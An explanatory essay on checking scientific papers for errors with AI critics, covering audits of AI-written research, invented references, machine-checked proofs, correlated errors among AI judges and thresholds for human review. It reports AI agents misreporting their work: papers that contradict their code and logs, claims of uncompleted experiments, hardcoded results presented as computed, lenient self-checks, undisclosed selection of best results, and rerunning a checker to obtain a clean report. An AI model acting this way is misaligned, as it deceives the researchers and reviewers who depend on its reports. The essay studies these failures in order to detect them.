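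One of the five papers was Castillo-Ramirez's own. He asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check a 2023 paper in *Semigroup Forum* because he had long wondered about a subtle calculation in its last section. The model found that the proof of Theorem 17 described certain sets incorrectly, and added that the theorem still seemed to hold once they were described properly. His co-author, Ramón Ruiz-Medina, had pointed out the same mistake a few months earlier. The authors already knew about the error, but a reader of the journal would not have known until Castillo-Ramirez mentioned it in his post.

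Five correct flags out of five is encouraging but weak evidence of high precision. A critic that was right only half the time would get five in a row about 3% of the time, and the usual 95% confidence interval extends down to 48%. Castillo-Ramirez says he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed, and there may have been quite a few. The MathArena project found major or minor errors in 36% of its older papers, and at that rate three dozen papers would include about 13 with an error. But Castillo-Ramirez checked published papers, often in different areas, and may have had a stricter definition of a mistake.

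He most values how quickly he can check a flag. If the AI reports that a lemma fails for *n* = 2 and shows why, he can confirm the failure in minutes, while checking all the paper's proofs might take him weeks. This makes it practical for one person to verify each flag before telling anyone else, which Hartgerink could not have done for 50,000 papers.

He is less sure what should happen once someone has confirmed a mistake, because journals rarely publish corrections. He proposes a public record linked to each paper, listing every reported mistake and whether it has been confirmed and fixed. He also suggests that journals offer an AI check at submission and have referees examine any concrete objections it produces.

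The record would address a weakness of the 2016 project. PubPeer doesn't review comments scientifically, so only the replies can help readers tell a false flag from a real error. In Castillo-Ramirez's record, readers could see that a flag was still unconfirmed, and a later entry could mark it as wrong without deleting it. He doesn't say who would confirm the flags. Any competent mathematician could confirm a counterexample, but for a disputed method in psychology or medicine, the record would need several judges and a way to show that they disagreed. It would also soon fill with unconfirmed entries if software added flags faster than people could examine them.

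## Checking papers that AI systems produced

Someone who flags an error in a human-written paper can ask its authors about it. If an AI system wrote the paper and the session that ran the experiments has ended, a new session of the same model can answer only from the saved files. But these files are often more complete than a human team's. An AI system usually saves every script, log and abandoned run to disk as it works, and a critic can read them, while few scientists publish all of this material.

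The files matter because the finished manuscript may give no hint of a fault. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, describes a 2025 paper with an AI as its main author that reported a success rate of 85.5%, give or take 4.5 points. The paper defined success as reaching a task's goal within a step limit, but the evaluation script set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise. The reported figure is plausible, so neither a rule-based check nor a careful reading of the text would give reason to question it, though anyone who opened the script could quickly see the problem.

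### 135 papers on open problems

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge this kind of access. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose 15 follow-up studies to their own papers. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its result fails. The scientists also approved a list of conditions that a good follow-up had to meet.

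Nine AI agents then attempted all 15 studies. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, the full list of conditions, internet access and unlimited time. The team relaunched each agent up to five times to improve its work. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, judged each of the 135 resulting papers four times, using the agents' code and logs as well as the text.

No paper met every condition, and 114 failed at least one of the conditions on integrity. Many had several kinds of defect.

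| Integrity defect | Papers out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The agent used data reserved for the final test during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported results for the method used as a baseline | 15 |
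| Values typed into the code and presented as computed | 2 |

The strict pass rule explains only a few of the 114 failures. The judge applied about 18 integrity conditions to each paper, and a paper failed if it missed even one. Under this rule, an agent with a 97% chance of meeting each condition would fail on 42% of its papers, if the chances were independent. But if meeting 90% of the conditions had been enough, 104 papers would still have failed.

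GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, was one of those six, so the overall failure rate may soon be out of date.

No paper met every condition, but this partly reflects poor documentation. In 128 papers, required files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the evaluation, were missing or inadequate. However, 83 papers also missed scientific targets that the scientists had set.

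The team read the records of 64 runs by hand and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had run, and took its list of experiments from the launch script. The program reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Comparing the results with the plan would have revealed the gap.

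### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A contradiction between a paper and its logs could mean that the agent invented a number or that it copied a real one from the wrong place. To find out which was more common, *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced numbers from 18 of the papers to the agents' files. Of the 211 numbers that reported a result, 158 came from the right source. Of the other 53, only six had no source in the files, and 47 were real values from a different experiment, measure or run. After correcting for how they chose the sample, the team estimates that about four in five unsupported numbers are real values from the wrong place.

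One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its own method, but the files list that value for the method that its own was meant to beat. Another reported 0.045 as an error, but that number was the standard deviation from a different test. The files don't show whether the agent meant to mislead.

The obvious automated check, searching the agent's files for each reported number, rarely catches these mix-ups because a long run produces so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere. The search found a match for between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, and for 88% of values that the team had deliberately made wrong.

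Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a rule-based check that also compares words. For each number in the paper, the check finds matching values in the result files and scores each match by how many words its label shares with the sentence or table around the number. It then repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered values, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 in place of 0.4583. It certifies the number only if its score is high enough and exceeds the scores of all the altered values.

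The program certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those (92%) came from the right source. But it certifies only about a third of properly sourced numbers, and most of the numbers it leaves uncertified are properly sourced too, so a journal that treated uncertified numbers as errors would mostly accuse papers wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognised 95% of the properly sourced numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the rule-based program.

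The labellers were members of the team, but two of them labelled 48 numbers independently and agreed on 94%.

### FabScore

Chen and colleagues built FabScore to check every numerical result in a paper against the paper's code. A coding agent lists the results in the tables and text, along with the figure labels, and treats each as a claim. It then looks for contradictions in the code and any saved logs. If these don't settle a claim, it runs the experiment and compares the output. It labels each claim as verified, impossible to verify, or fabricated, with separate fabrication labels for data, procedures and results that differ from what the paper describes.

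"Fabrication" here means only a mismatch, so even an honest programming bug can count. Unlike the US misconduct rule, FabScore doesn't consider intent.

Six AI researchers checked the flags that FabScore raised on 30 papers. With Claude Code as the coding agent, FabScore raised 144 flags, and the researchers confirmed 142 (98.6% precision). With OpenAI's Codex, it raised 337, and they confirmed 270 (80.1%). The team chose Claude Code for its main audit because false accusations of fabrication are especially harmful.

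The team didn't measure recall, but the comparison between the two agents gives a rough upper limit. If both divided the papers into claims in the same way, the 30 papers contained at least 270 fabrications, and Claude Code found at most 142 of them. That puts its recall at no more than 53%, so the main audit probably undercounts fabrications.

That audit covered 144 papers and 6,978 claims. FabScore verified 50.0% of the claims, could not verify 28.8%, and labelled 21.2% as fabrications. The rates differed widely by source.

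| Source of the papers | Papers | Claims labelled fabricated | Papers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | under 14% | 43% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 51% | 50% |
| Agents4Science conference (2025) | 54 | 27% | 70% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 0.4% | 10% |

The first, second and fourth rows are automated research systems. Agents4Science accepted papers whose main author was an AI, and people helped with some of the work. Peer review there filtered out few of the problems, since 59% of the accepted papers contained a fabrication, compared with 81% of the rejected papers.

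FARS, the newest system, did far better than the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that its more advanced models and its use of several cooperating agents may explain this. Newer agents may also invent data less often and misdescribe their work more often, though the evidence is weak. Typed-in or simulated values made up 45% of the procedural fabrications that FabScore found, while only two of the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* presented typed-in values as computed. But the two audits used different tasks and definitions, and the agents in *Into the Unknown* were given the integrity conditions beforehand.

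FabScore's flags also show how little a critic can learn from the manuscript alone. The conference had published AI-written reviews of its submissions. These reviews had raised concerns about only 142 (13.8%) of the 1,027 fabrications that FabScore found in the submissions. For faults in the experimental procedure, the share was 10.2%. The reviews that caught a fabrication usually did so because two parts of the paper contradicted each other. Only 4% did so by noticing that the code differed from the text.

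### A thousand papers on economic policy

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott built their CRED benchmark to check 1,000 papers from the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) at the University of Zurich. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Opus 4.6 chooses a question, downloads public data, writes and runs the analysis, and drafts and revises the paper. Eleven models from seven companies rank the ideas, review the drafts, audit the code and compare the papers with published research, and no model evaluates its own work.

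The pipeline uses only real data. If it keeps to this rule, it avoids the most common data fabrication in FabScore's audit, the use of mock data in place of the real dataset. But real data and working code don't prevent selective reporting. An agent could run 20 regressions on a policy that has no effect and report the one with the lowest p-value. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below .05 would be 64%. The paper would look the same as one based on a single regression, and its code would reproduce the result exactly.

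Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* describes an outside analysis that looked for p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses and reporting the ones that give significant results, in 651 of the APE papers by sending their text to OpenAI's models. A complete log of the runs would be better evidence, because it would show how many regressions the agent tried.

Selective reporting does occur in other automated research. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) found that two open-source systems chose which results to report after seeing them, picked easy benchmarks, let test data leak into training and misused performance measures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an October 2026 study by Epoch AI in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed the selection barely or not at all. The agents' transcripts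 showed that they knew what they were doing. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the researchers removed the improper selection.

Even an excellent critic wouldn't directly give an error rate for the 1,000 papers. If a critic flags a share *q* of the papers, catches a share *r* of the faulty ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the sound ones, then the share that are really faulty is

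*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Suppose an AI critic flags 400 of 1,000 papers and has a recall of 99%, meaning that it flags 99% of the faulty papers. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the sound papers, about 34% of the 1,000 papers are faulty, but if it wrongly flags 30%, only about 14% are. The CRED figures supply the recall, at least for papers with a single error of a listed type, but the estimate depends just as much on how often the critic wrongly flags sound papers. Researchers can measure that only by having people examine papers that may be sound.

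### References that do not exist

Invented references should be one of the easiest faults to check, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. Most of these papers have human authors, some of whom let a language model suggest references.

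The team searched for each title in two large databases and matched 95.1% of the references. A small language model then removed items that weren't academic works, such as news stories, and cleaned up titles that the software had extracted badly. That left 1.54% unmatched, which the team looked up on Google Scholar.

Many of the references still unmatched were real but obscure or badly formatted. The rate of unmatched references had been roughly constant until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the team treated that rate as ordinary error and counted only the excess as invented. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. The team estimates that these four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

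This method can estimate the total number of fake references without identifying them, but a journal that wants to challenge an author has to know which ones are fake. That is hard because fake references are rare. At arXiv's rate, 10,000 references would include 39 invented ones. A checker that caught all 39 but failed to find 1% of the real references would also flag about 100 real ones, so only 28% of the flagged references would be fake. To raise that share to 90%, the checker could fail to find only about four of the 9,961 real references.

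Looser matching reduces false flags but misses more fakes. A checker that accepts approximate titles won't flag a real reference over a typo, but it may also accept an invented title that resembles a real one. Zhao and colleagues chose to be lenient. They checked only titles, so a real title with invented authors would pass. They also accepted a work if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, even without a record of the work itself. An invented reference could therefore pass if enough authors had copied it. For these reasons, the team regards its total as a lower bound.

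Human screening catches few invented references. The team estimates that 79% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. In 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and later appeared in journals, 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Most affected papers contain only a few invented references, scattered among real ones, so a reviewer who looks up a handful will probably miss them. In a list of 50 references with two fakes, checking five at random would miss both about 81% of the time.

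### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model wrote on 372 open problems in mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two used a construction that failed for the same reason.

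Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 14 other proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for mathematics at the frontier. In all, the faults found in four days affect 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the release. The true error rate may be higher, because many of the manuscripts are long and need specialist readers.

OpenAI supplied a complete machine-checked proof for 42% of the results. These proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a small program checks that every step follows from the previous ones. The check catches any sign error that breaks the argument. A statement with a complete Lean proof is true, so nobody needs to trust the model that wrote the proof or look for gaps in it.

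But Lean only checks the proof of the statement in the file, so a reader still has to check that this statement is the theorem the paper claims. The two can differ in ways that are easy to overlook. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula with such a subtraction may not mean what it means in the paper. A theorem may also assume conditions that nothing can satisfy. Lean will accept a proof of it, because any claim about all members of an empty set is true, but the theorem is worthless. The reader should also have Lean list the proof's axioms, in case the author added the hard part as an assumption.

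As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the papers' claims. Checking this is usually far less work than reading the proofs. One manuscript takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. Leech and colleagues see little room for a mismatch between that statement and the paper's claim. A statement that depends on new definitions takes longer to check, because the reader has to check each definition too.

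For the 58% of results without a complete formal proof, someone still has to follow the argument, and sometimes the other arguments it relies on. One manuscript is about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The manuscript's 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. As the sign error showed, one mistake can invalidate several papers when a model builds on its own unpublished work.

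### Does a critic share the author's blind spots?

When a machine-written argument can't be verified with a proof checker or against logs, people usually ask another model to review it. If that model resembles the one that wrote the argument, it may accept a mistake for the same reason the first model made it.

Part of the problem is that most models correct an error less readily when it is in their own output than when it is in someone else's, as *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found. The study reports a blind-spot rate of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average of 64.5% for 14 open models. The models could correct the errors, and adding a word such as "But" after the mistake often prompted them to do so.

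This suggests an easy remedy, which is to have the model review its work in a new session where the work appears to be someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* reported that this helps. But a later paper by the same author, Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found that the gain was not significant after excluding one run of doubtful origin. In that run, 92% of the recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, so Song could not confirm that they were a model's unedited output. Checking a paper's files for typed-in values can therefore be worthwhile.

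Song also tested whether a different model makes a better second reviewer. The test used 30 pieces of code and text by Claude Opus 4.6 with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised the share to 56.7%. But this mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small model from another company scored no higher than Opus 4.6.

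Planted errors are also a weak test of whether a reviewing model shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the paper. Someone added them after the paper was written, so they needn't reflect anything that model got wrong. Its own mistakes are ones it failed to catch, and another session of the same model is more likely to miss them too.

Multiple-choice tests provide better evidence on real mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one test, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. Shared errors were more common between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

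Shared errors matter for a critic that solves a problem itself and compares the answers. Suppose the critic also fails half of the questions that the author got wrong. If both give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the critic would accept 30% of the author's wrong answers, compared with 17% if its own wrong answers were random. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used models as judges. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially related ones, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

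Adding more critics helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and more among the strongest ones, even across companies. If *n* judges all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is about as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. At 0.21, ten judges are worth about 3.5. APE's eleven models would also be worth about 3.5 if their errors were equally correlated, and no number of additional judges could raise the total above 4.8. Using several companies' models is still better than using one, but unanimous approval from eleven of them is much weaker evidence than it looks.

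A judge might also favour its own company's models, which is a concern for *Into the Unknown* because GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The table shows the share of integrity conditions that each judge marked as failed.

| Agents that wrote the papers | Judge: GPT-6 Astra | Judge: Claude Opus 5.5 |
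|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges rated OpenAI's agents best, so bias towards its own company can't be the only reason GPT-6 Astra preferred them. Measured in percentage points, Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference between companies was not statistically significant. In relative terms, Claude was more lenient towards OpenAI's agents, failing them 63% less often than GPT-6 Astra did, while it failed Anthropic's 51% less often. Neither calculation shows which judge was right, because nobody has settled the 438 verdicts on which they disagreed.

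The papers from *Into the Unknown* could support a more direct test. Alfaqeeh and colleagues have already identified 47 numbers that agents misattributed without anyone planting the errors, and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of them as correct. With a few hundred such mistakes from each company's agents, researchers could compare how often a critic misses mistakes made by models from its own company and by other models.

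## Deciding which flags people should examine

At an hour per verdict, one person would need about eleven weeks to settle the 438 verdicts on which those two judges disagreed. Critics produce flags much faster than people can examine them, so someone has to choose which ones to check. OpenAI had to make this choice for the model that reviews its programmers' code, and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a rule for it.

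### Costs and thresholds

Under OpenAI's rule, a flag is worth reporting if

P(correct) × cost saved > cost of human verification + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The benefit of a correct flag, the effort of checking and the harm of a false flag can all be measured in hours. Suppose a correct flag saves 10 hours of later work, checking any flag takes 1 hour, and a false one adds the equivalent of 2 more hours in correspondence and lost goodwill. At 25% confidence, the expected saving and the expected loss are both 2.5 hours, so flags above that level are worth reporting. A critic could therefore be useful even if two in three of its flags were wrong.

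A public accusation is different. If a false one costs the accused scientist and everyone else involved 50 hours, the two sides are equal at 85% confidence. In general, if a correct flag saves *S* hours, checking takes *V* hours and a false alarm costs *A* hours, the threshold is

*p* > (*V* + *A*) / (*S* + *A*).

When *S* is smaller than *V*, the threshold is above 100%, so even a flag that is certainly correct isn't worth reporting. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

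The 85% threshold applies to flags that go public before anyone has checked them. If a person checks each flag privately first and wrongly confirms only 5% of the false ones, the average time lost to a false flag drops from 50 hours to 2.5, and the threshold drops to 28%. About 60% of statcheck's flags were correct in the hand-checked articles, which would be enough to justify checking them privately but not posting them unchecked on PubPeer. Even the case for private checking assumes that a correct flag saves ten hours, and most of the inconsistencies statcheck finds are too minor to save that much.

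The threshold applies to each flag separately, so a critic can be accurate on average and still report flags that nobody should spend time on. Suppose a critic reports 80 flags that are each 95% likely to be right and 20 that are each 15% likely. About 79 of the 100 are correct, but with the first set of figures, examining each of the last 20 loses 1.2 hours on average.

There may also be more worthwhile flags than hours to check them. An editor should then start with the flags that gain the most per hour of checking, which aren't always the most likely to be right. For example, an objection to a proof might have a 40% chance of being right, save 100 hours if it is, and take 5 hours to check. On average, checking it gains a net 7 hours per hour spent. A flag on a table that is 95% likely to be right, would save one hour and takes ten minutes to check gains fewer than 5. Both figures ignore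 the harm from false alarms. The editor should check the objection to the proof first, even though it is probably wrong.

### OpenAI's code reviewer in use

Trębacz and colleagues chose a high threshold and accepted somewhat lower recall, because programmers stop using a reviewer that is slow or raises too many false alarms. Their model reviews every code change proposed inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

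Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the automated comments, and more than 80% of their reactions to comments were positive. These figures suggest the comments are useful, but they don't measure precision. A programmer may change a line just to clear a comment, or may agree that there is a bug and leave it for later. The programmers who leave reactions may also not be typical.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Programmers acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, though they acknowledge that the two sets of changes differ. The rate may be lower for AI-written code because more of the comments are wrong, or because people look less carefully at comments on code they didn't write.

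In a second, more concerning test, the team reran the reviewer on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, varying how much computing it could use. At every budget, it found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in AI-written code, and its recall on AI-written code fell faster as the budget shrank. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, but the AI-written code may also have contained harder problems. The test also leaves out any problem that the earlier reviewer missed.

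Instructions can move the reviewer's threshold, from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to reporting as many findings as possible. Lowering the threshold raises recall but reduces precision. But when the team gave a model access to the whole code base and let it run programs, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. The equivalent for a critic of research papers would be access to the authors' data, code and logs, so an editor who gets too many false flags might do better to ask for those files than to raise the threshold.

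### Adding a second check

A second check on each flag can also raise precision. In the earlier example of 1,000 papers, 60 had a major error, and the checker produced 54 correct flags and 94 false ones. Suppose a second model examines all 148 flags, keeps 95% of the correct ones and removes 80% of the false ones. That leaves about 51 correct flags and 19 false ones. Precision rises from 36% to 73%, while recall falls from 90% to about 86%. People examine about 70 flags instead of 148, but they miss about three more real errors.

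That trade is good at a base rate of 6%, but it can be bad when most papers are faulty. The table shows the total hours gained or lost by applying OpenAI's rule to both collections from the earlier example, again assuming 10 hours saved and 1 hour to verify.

| Collection and cost of a false alarm | First check only | With second check |
|---|---|---|
| 60 faulty papers, 2 hours | +204 | +405 |
| 60 faulty papers, 50 hours | −4,308 | −497 |
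| 600 faulty papers, 2 hours | +4,740 | +4,593 |
| 600 faulty papers, 50 hours | +2,820 | +4,209 |

In the third row, the second check does slightly more harm than good. The first check produced 540 correct flags and 40 false ones, and the second discards 27 of the correct flags to remove 32 of the false ones. About 46% of the discarded flags were correct, well above the 25% threshold, so a person should have examined them. In the mostly sound collection, fewer than 4% of the discarded flags were correct. An editor who receives many weak AI-produced papers might therefore do better without the second check, as long as the flags stay private.

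The second row shows that even 73% precision isn't enough for unchecked public accusations. A third check as good as the second would raise precision to about 93% and make the total positive, but only if its mistakes were independent of the earlier ones. That is unlikely, because two models have already wrongly accepted the 19 false flags that remain.

### CriticGPT and human filters

A person can also do the second check. OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and recorded what they had done. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the altered code, taking about 50 minutes per answer.

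CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers' shorter critiques and, to a lesser extent, to gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries. They add that some people could surely outperform the models. The models' main weakness was that they invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did.

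In another test, reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone. They also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of people working alone, because reviewers let through some of CriticGPT's false flags.

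CriticGPT also helped people find errors in answers that had already passed review. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers without a critique rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. Some of the difference may come from confident critiques persuading people. Without adjusting for this, 24% is just below the 25% threshold in the first example.

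McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many problems CriticGPT reported. Their program generated 28 critiques of each answer and picked the one with the highest value of

quality score + *λ* × number of passages criticised,

where another model, trained on people's ratings, supplied the quality score. A larger *λ* gave longer critiques that caught more bugs and invented more. The team didn't know which setting was best, because finding out would have meant training a separate model with each one. OpenAI's later rule can provide an answer for critiques that people read, if someone can estimate the costs.

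The 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest. CriticGPT read short pieces of code and could not run them, and Trębacz and colleagues write that it wasn't suitable for practical use. Their reviewer can open other files and test whether a suspected problem is real, but invented problems persist. Given only the changed lines and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Dedicated training reduced the share of incorrect and unimportant comments. No comparable experiment shows how much human filtering improves the results of these newer critics. People may have fewer false flags to remove, but the remaining ones are probably more convincing.

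### Confidence scores that can't be trusted

To apply the rule, an editor needs the probability that a flag is correct. The critic can supply a number, but Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found such scores too poorly calibrated for deciding when human review is unnecessary. Suppose each false alarm wastes 50 hours and a critic reports 90% confidence in its flags. By the rule, posting one of these flags publicly should gain 3 hours on average. If only 60% of them are correct, posting one loses 15 hours on average.

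A model's stated probability can also change for reasons unrelated to the question. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two research proposals was better and how likely that was. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' answers by up to 25 percentage points. The test didn't involve flags on papers, but a shift of that size would move many flags across any threshold for human review.

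Measured precision is a safer basis for the decision. A journal can sort a critic's flags into groups, such as wrong calculations, missing references and objections to a method, and have people judge a random sample from each. If 60 of 100 sampled objections to methods are right, the journal can treat every new flag in that group as about 60% likely to be right, whatever confidence the critic reports. The margin of error on 100 judgements is about 10 points, so these flags fall between the 25% and 85% thresholds. If flags with higher confidence scores turn out to be right more often, the journal can also group flags by score.

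The journal would have to repeat the exercise when its submissions change, because precision depends on the base rate. Precision measured on last year's papers could be badly wrong for this year's if many more of them are AI-produced.

### What a clean report is worth

A report with no flags also becomes harder to interpret once authors can run the same checker before they submit. Authors fix errors that would otherwise have reached the journal, which is good, but the journal then can't use those errors as a clue to others that the checker can't detect.

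Suppose careful teams write 500 of a journal's 1,000 submissions and careless teams write the other 500. The checker finds every calculation error but never detects omissions, such as an outcome the team measured but didn't report. Among the careless teams' papers, 80% contain a calculation error and 40% contain an omission. Among the careful teams' papers, the shares are 20% and 10%. Within each group, the two faults occur independently.

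| Papers | Number | With an omission | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors haven't used the checker, flagged | 500 | 170 | 34% |
| Authors haven't used the checker, no flags | 500 | 80 | 16% |
| Authors have used it and fixed every flag | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |

Before authors use the checker, a paper without flags probably comes from a careful team, so only 16% of such papers have an omission. After authors use it, no paper has flags, and 25% have an omission. 500 papers have improved and none have become worse, but an editor who still treats the absence of flags as a sign of care will trust too many papers.

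The size of the effect depends on these invented numbers, and there is no effect if calculation errors and omissions are unrelated. A similar effect may already be occurring in mathematics, if authors' own AI checks explain why MathArena found fewer errors in recent papers. Journals that run statcheck in peer review face the same problem, because a clean statcheck report on an article they publish now partly reflects their policy.

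Authors can also get a clean report without fixing anything. If a critic has a 60% chance of catching an error each time it reads a paper, an AI system that runs the check five times, making only cosmetic changes between attempts, has a 92% chance of getting at least one clean report. The true chance is probably lower because the attempts aren't independent. Still, a report that the author chose to submit is weaker evidence than one from the journal's own run.

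Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained to satisfy a reviewer may learn to produce overly cautious or stylised output, which makes later review harder. They treat running checks during training as a separate task from producing reviews for people to read. Training checks can be oversensitive because their false alarms don't take up a programmer's time. A journal could similarly encourage authors to use one critic freely and keep another for its own use, preferably one that makes different mistakes.

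The journal would still need people to read a random sample of the papers that pass. If they examined 50 and found serious errors in five, the rate among all papers without flags would probably be between 4% and 21%. This estimate is imprecise, but no count of flags could provide one. The text of a paper can also mislead a reviewing model, and a random human check may reveal that too. Trębacz and colleagues see overreliance as a serious risk with their own reviewer, because teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

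### Judgements that still need people

People also need to answer questions that calculations and test runs can't settle, such as whether a comparison group was good enough or whether an omission matters. Baig and colleagues' TASTE benchmark tests a similar kind of judgement by measuring whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each set of three proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two at least two points apart.

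The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that researcher on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%, based on scores from the two people who had not taken part in the same discussion. The other models scored between about 41% and the high 50s. With only 92 pairs, those scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they are among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

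The human figure overstates how reliably researchers judge proposals on their own, though. Before discussion, they agreed on proposals for the same question only 53% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Agreement was clearly better than chance only after discussion, and only when the researcher felt highly confident. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the models had no chance to confer, and one author accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which may be too little to form a considered opinion.

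Some of the models' failures also look fixable. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When the team hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 points.

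Models do much better when experiments can show who was right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the best expert attempt on each problem. The 95% range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times the experts' efficiency, but the model is ahead even at the lower end. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers published the following year. The proposals matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Good ideas that nobody pursued earn no credit in this test, so it measures how closely proposals resemble human researchers' work more than how good they are.

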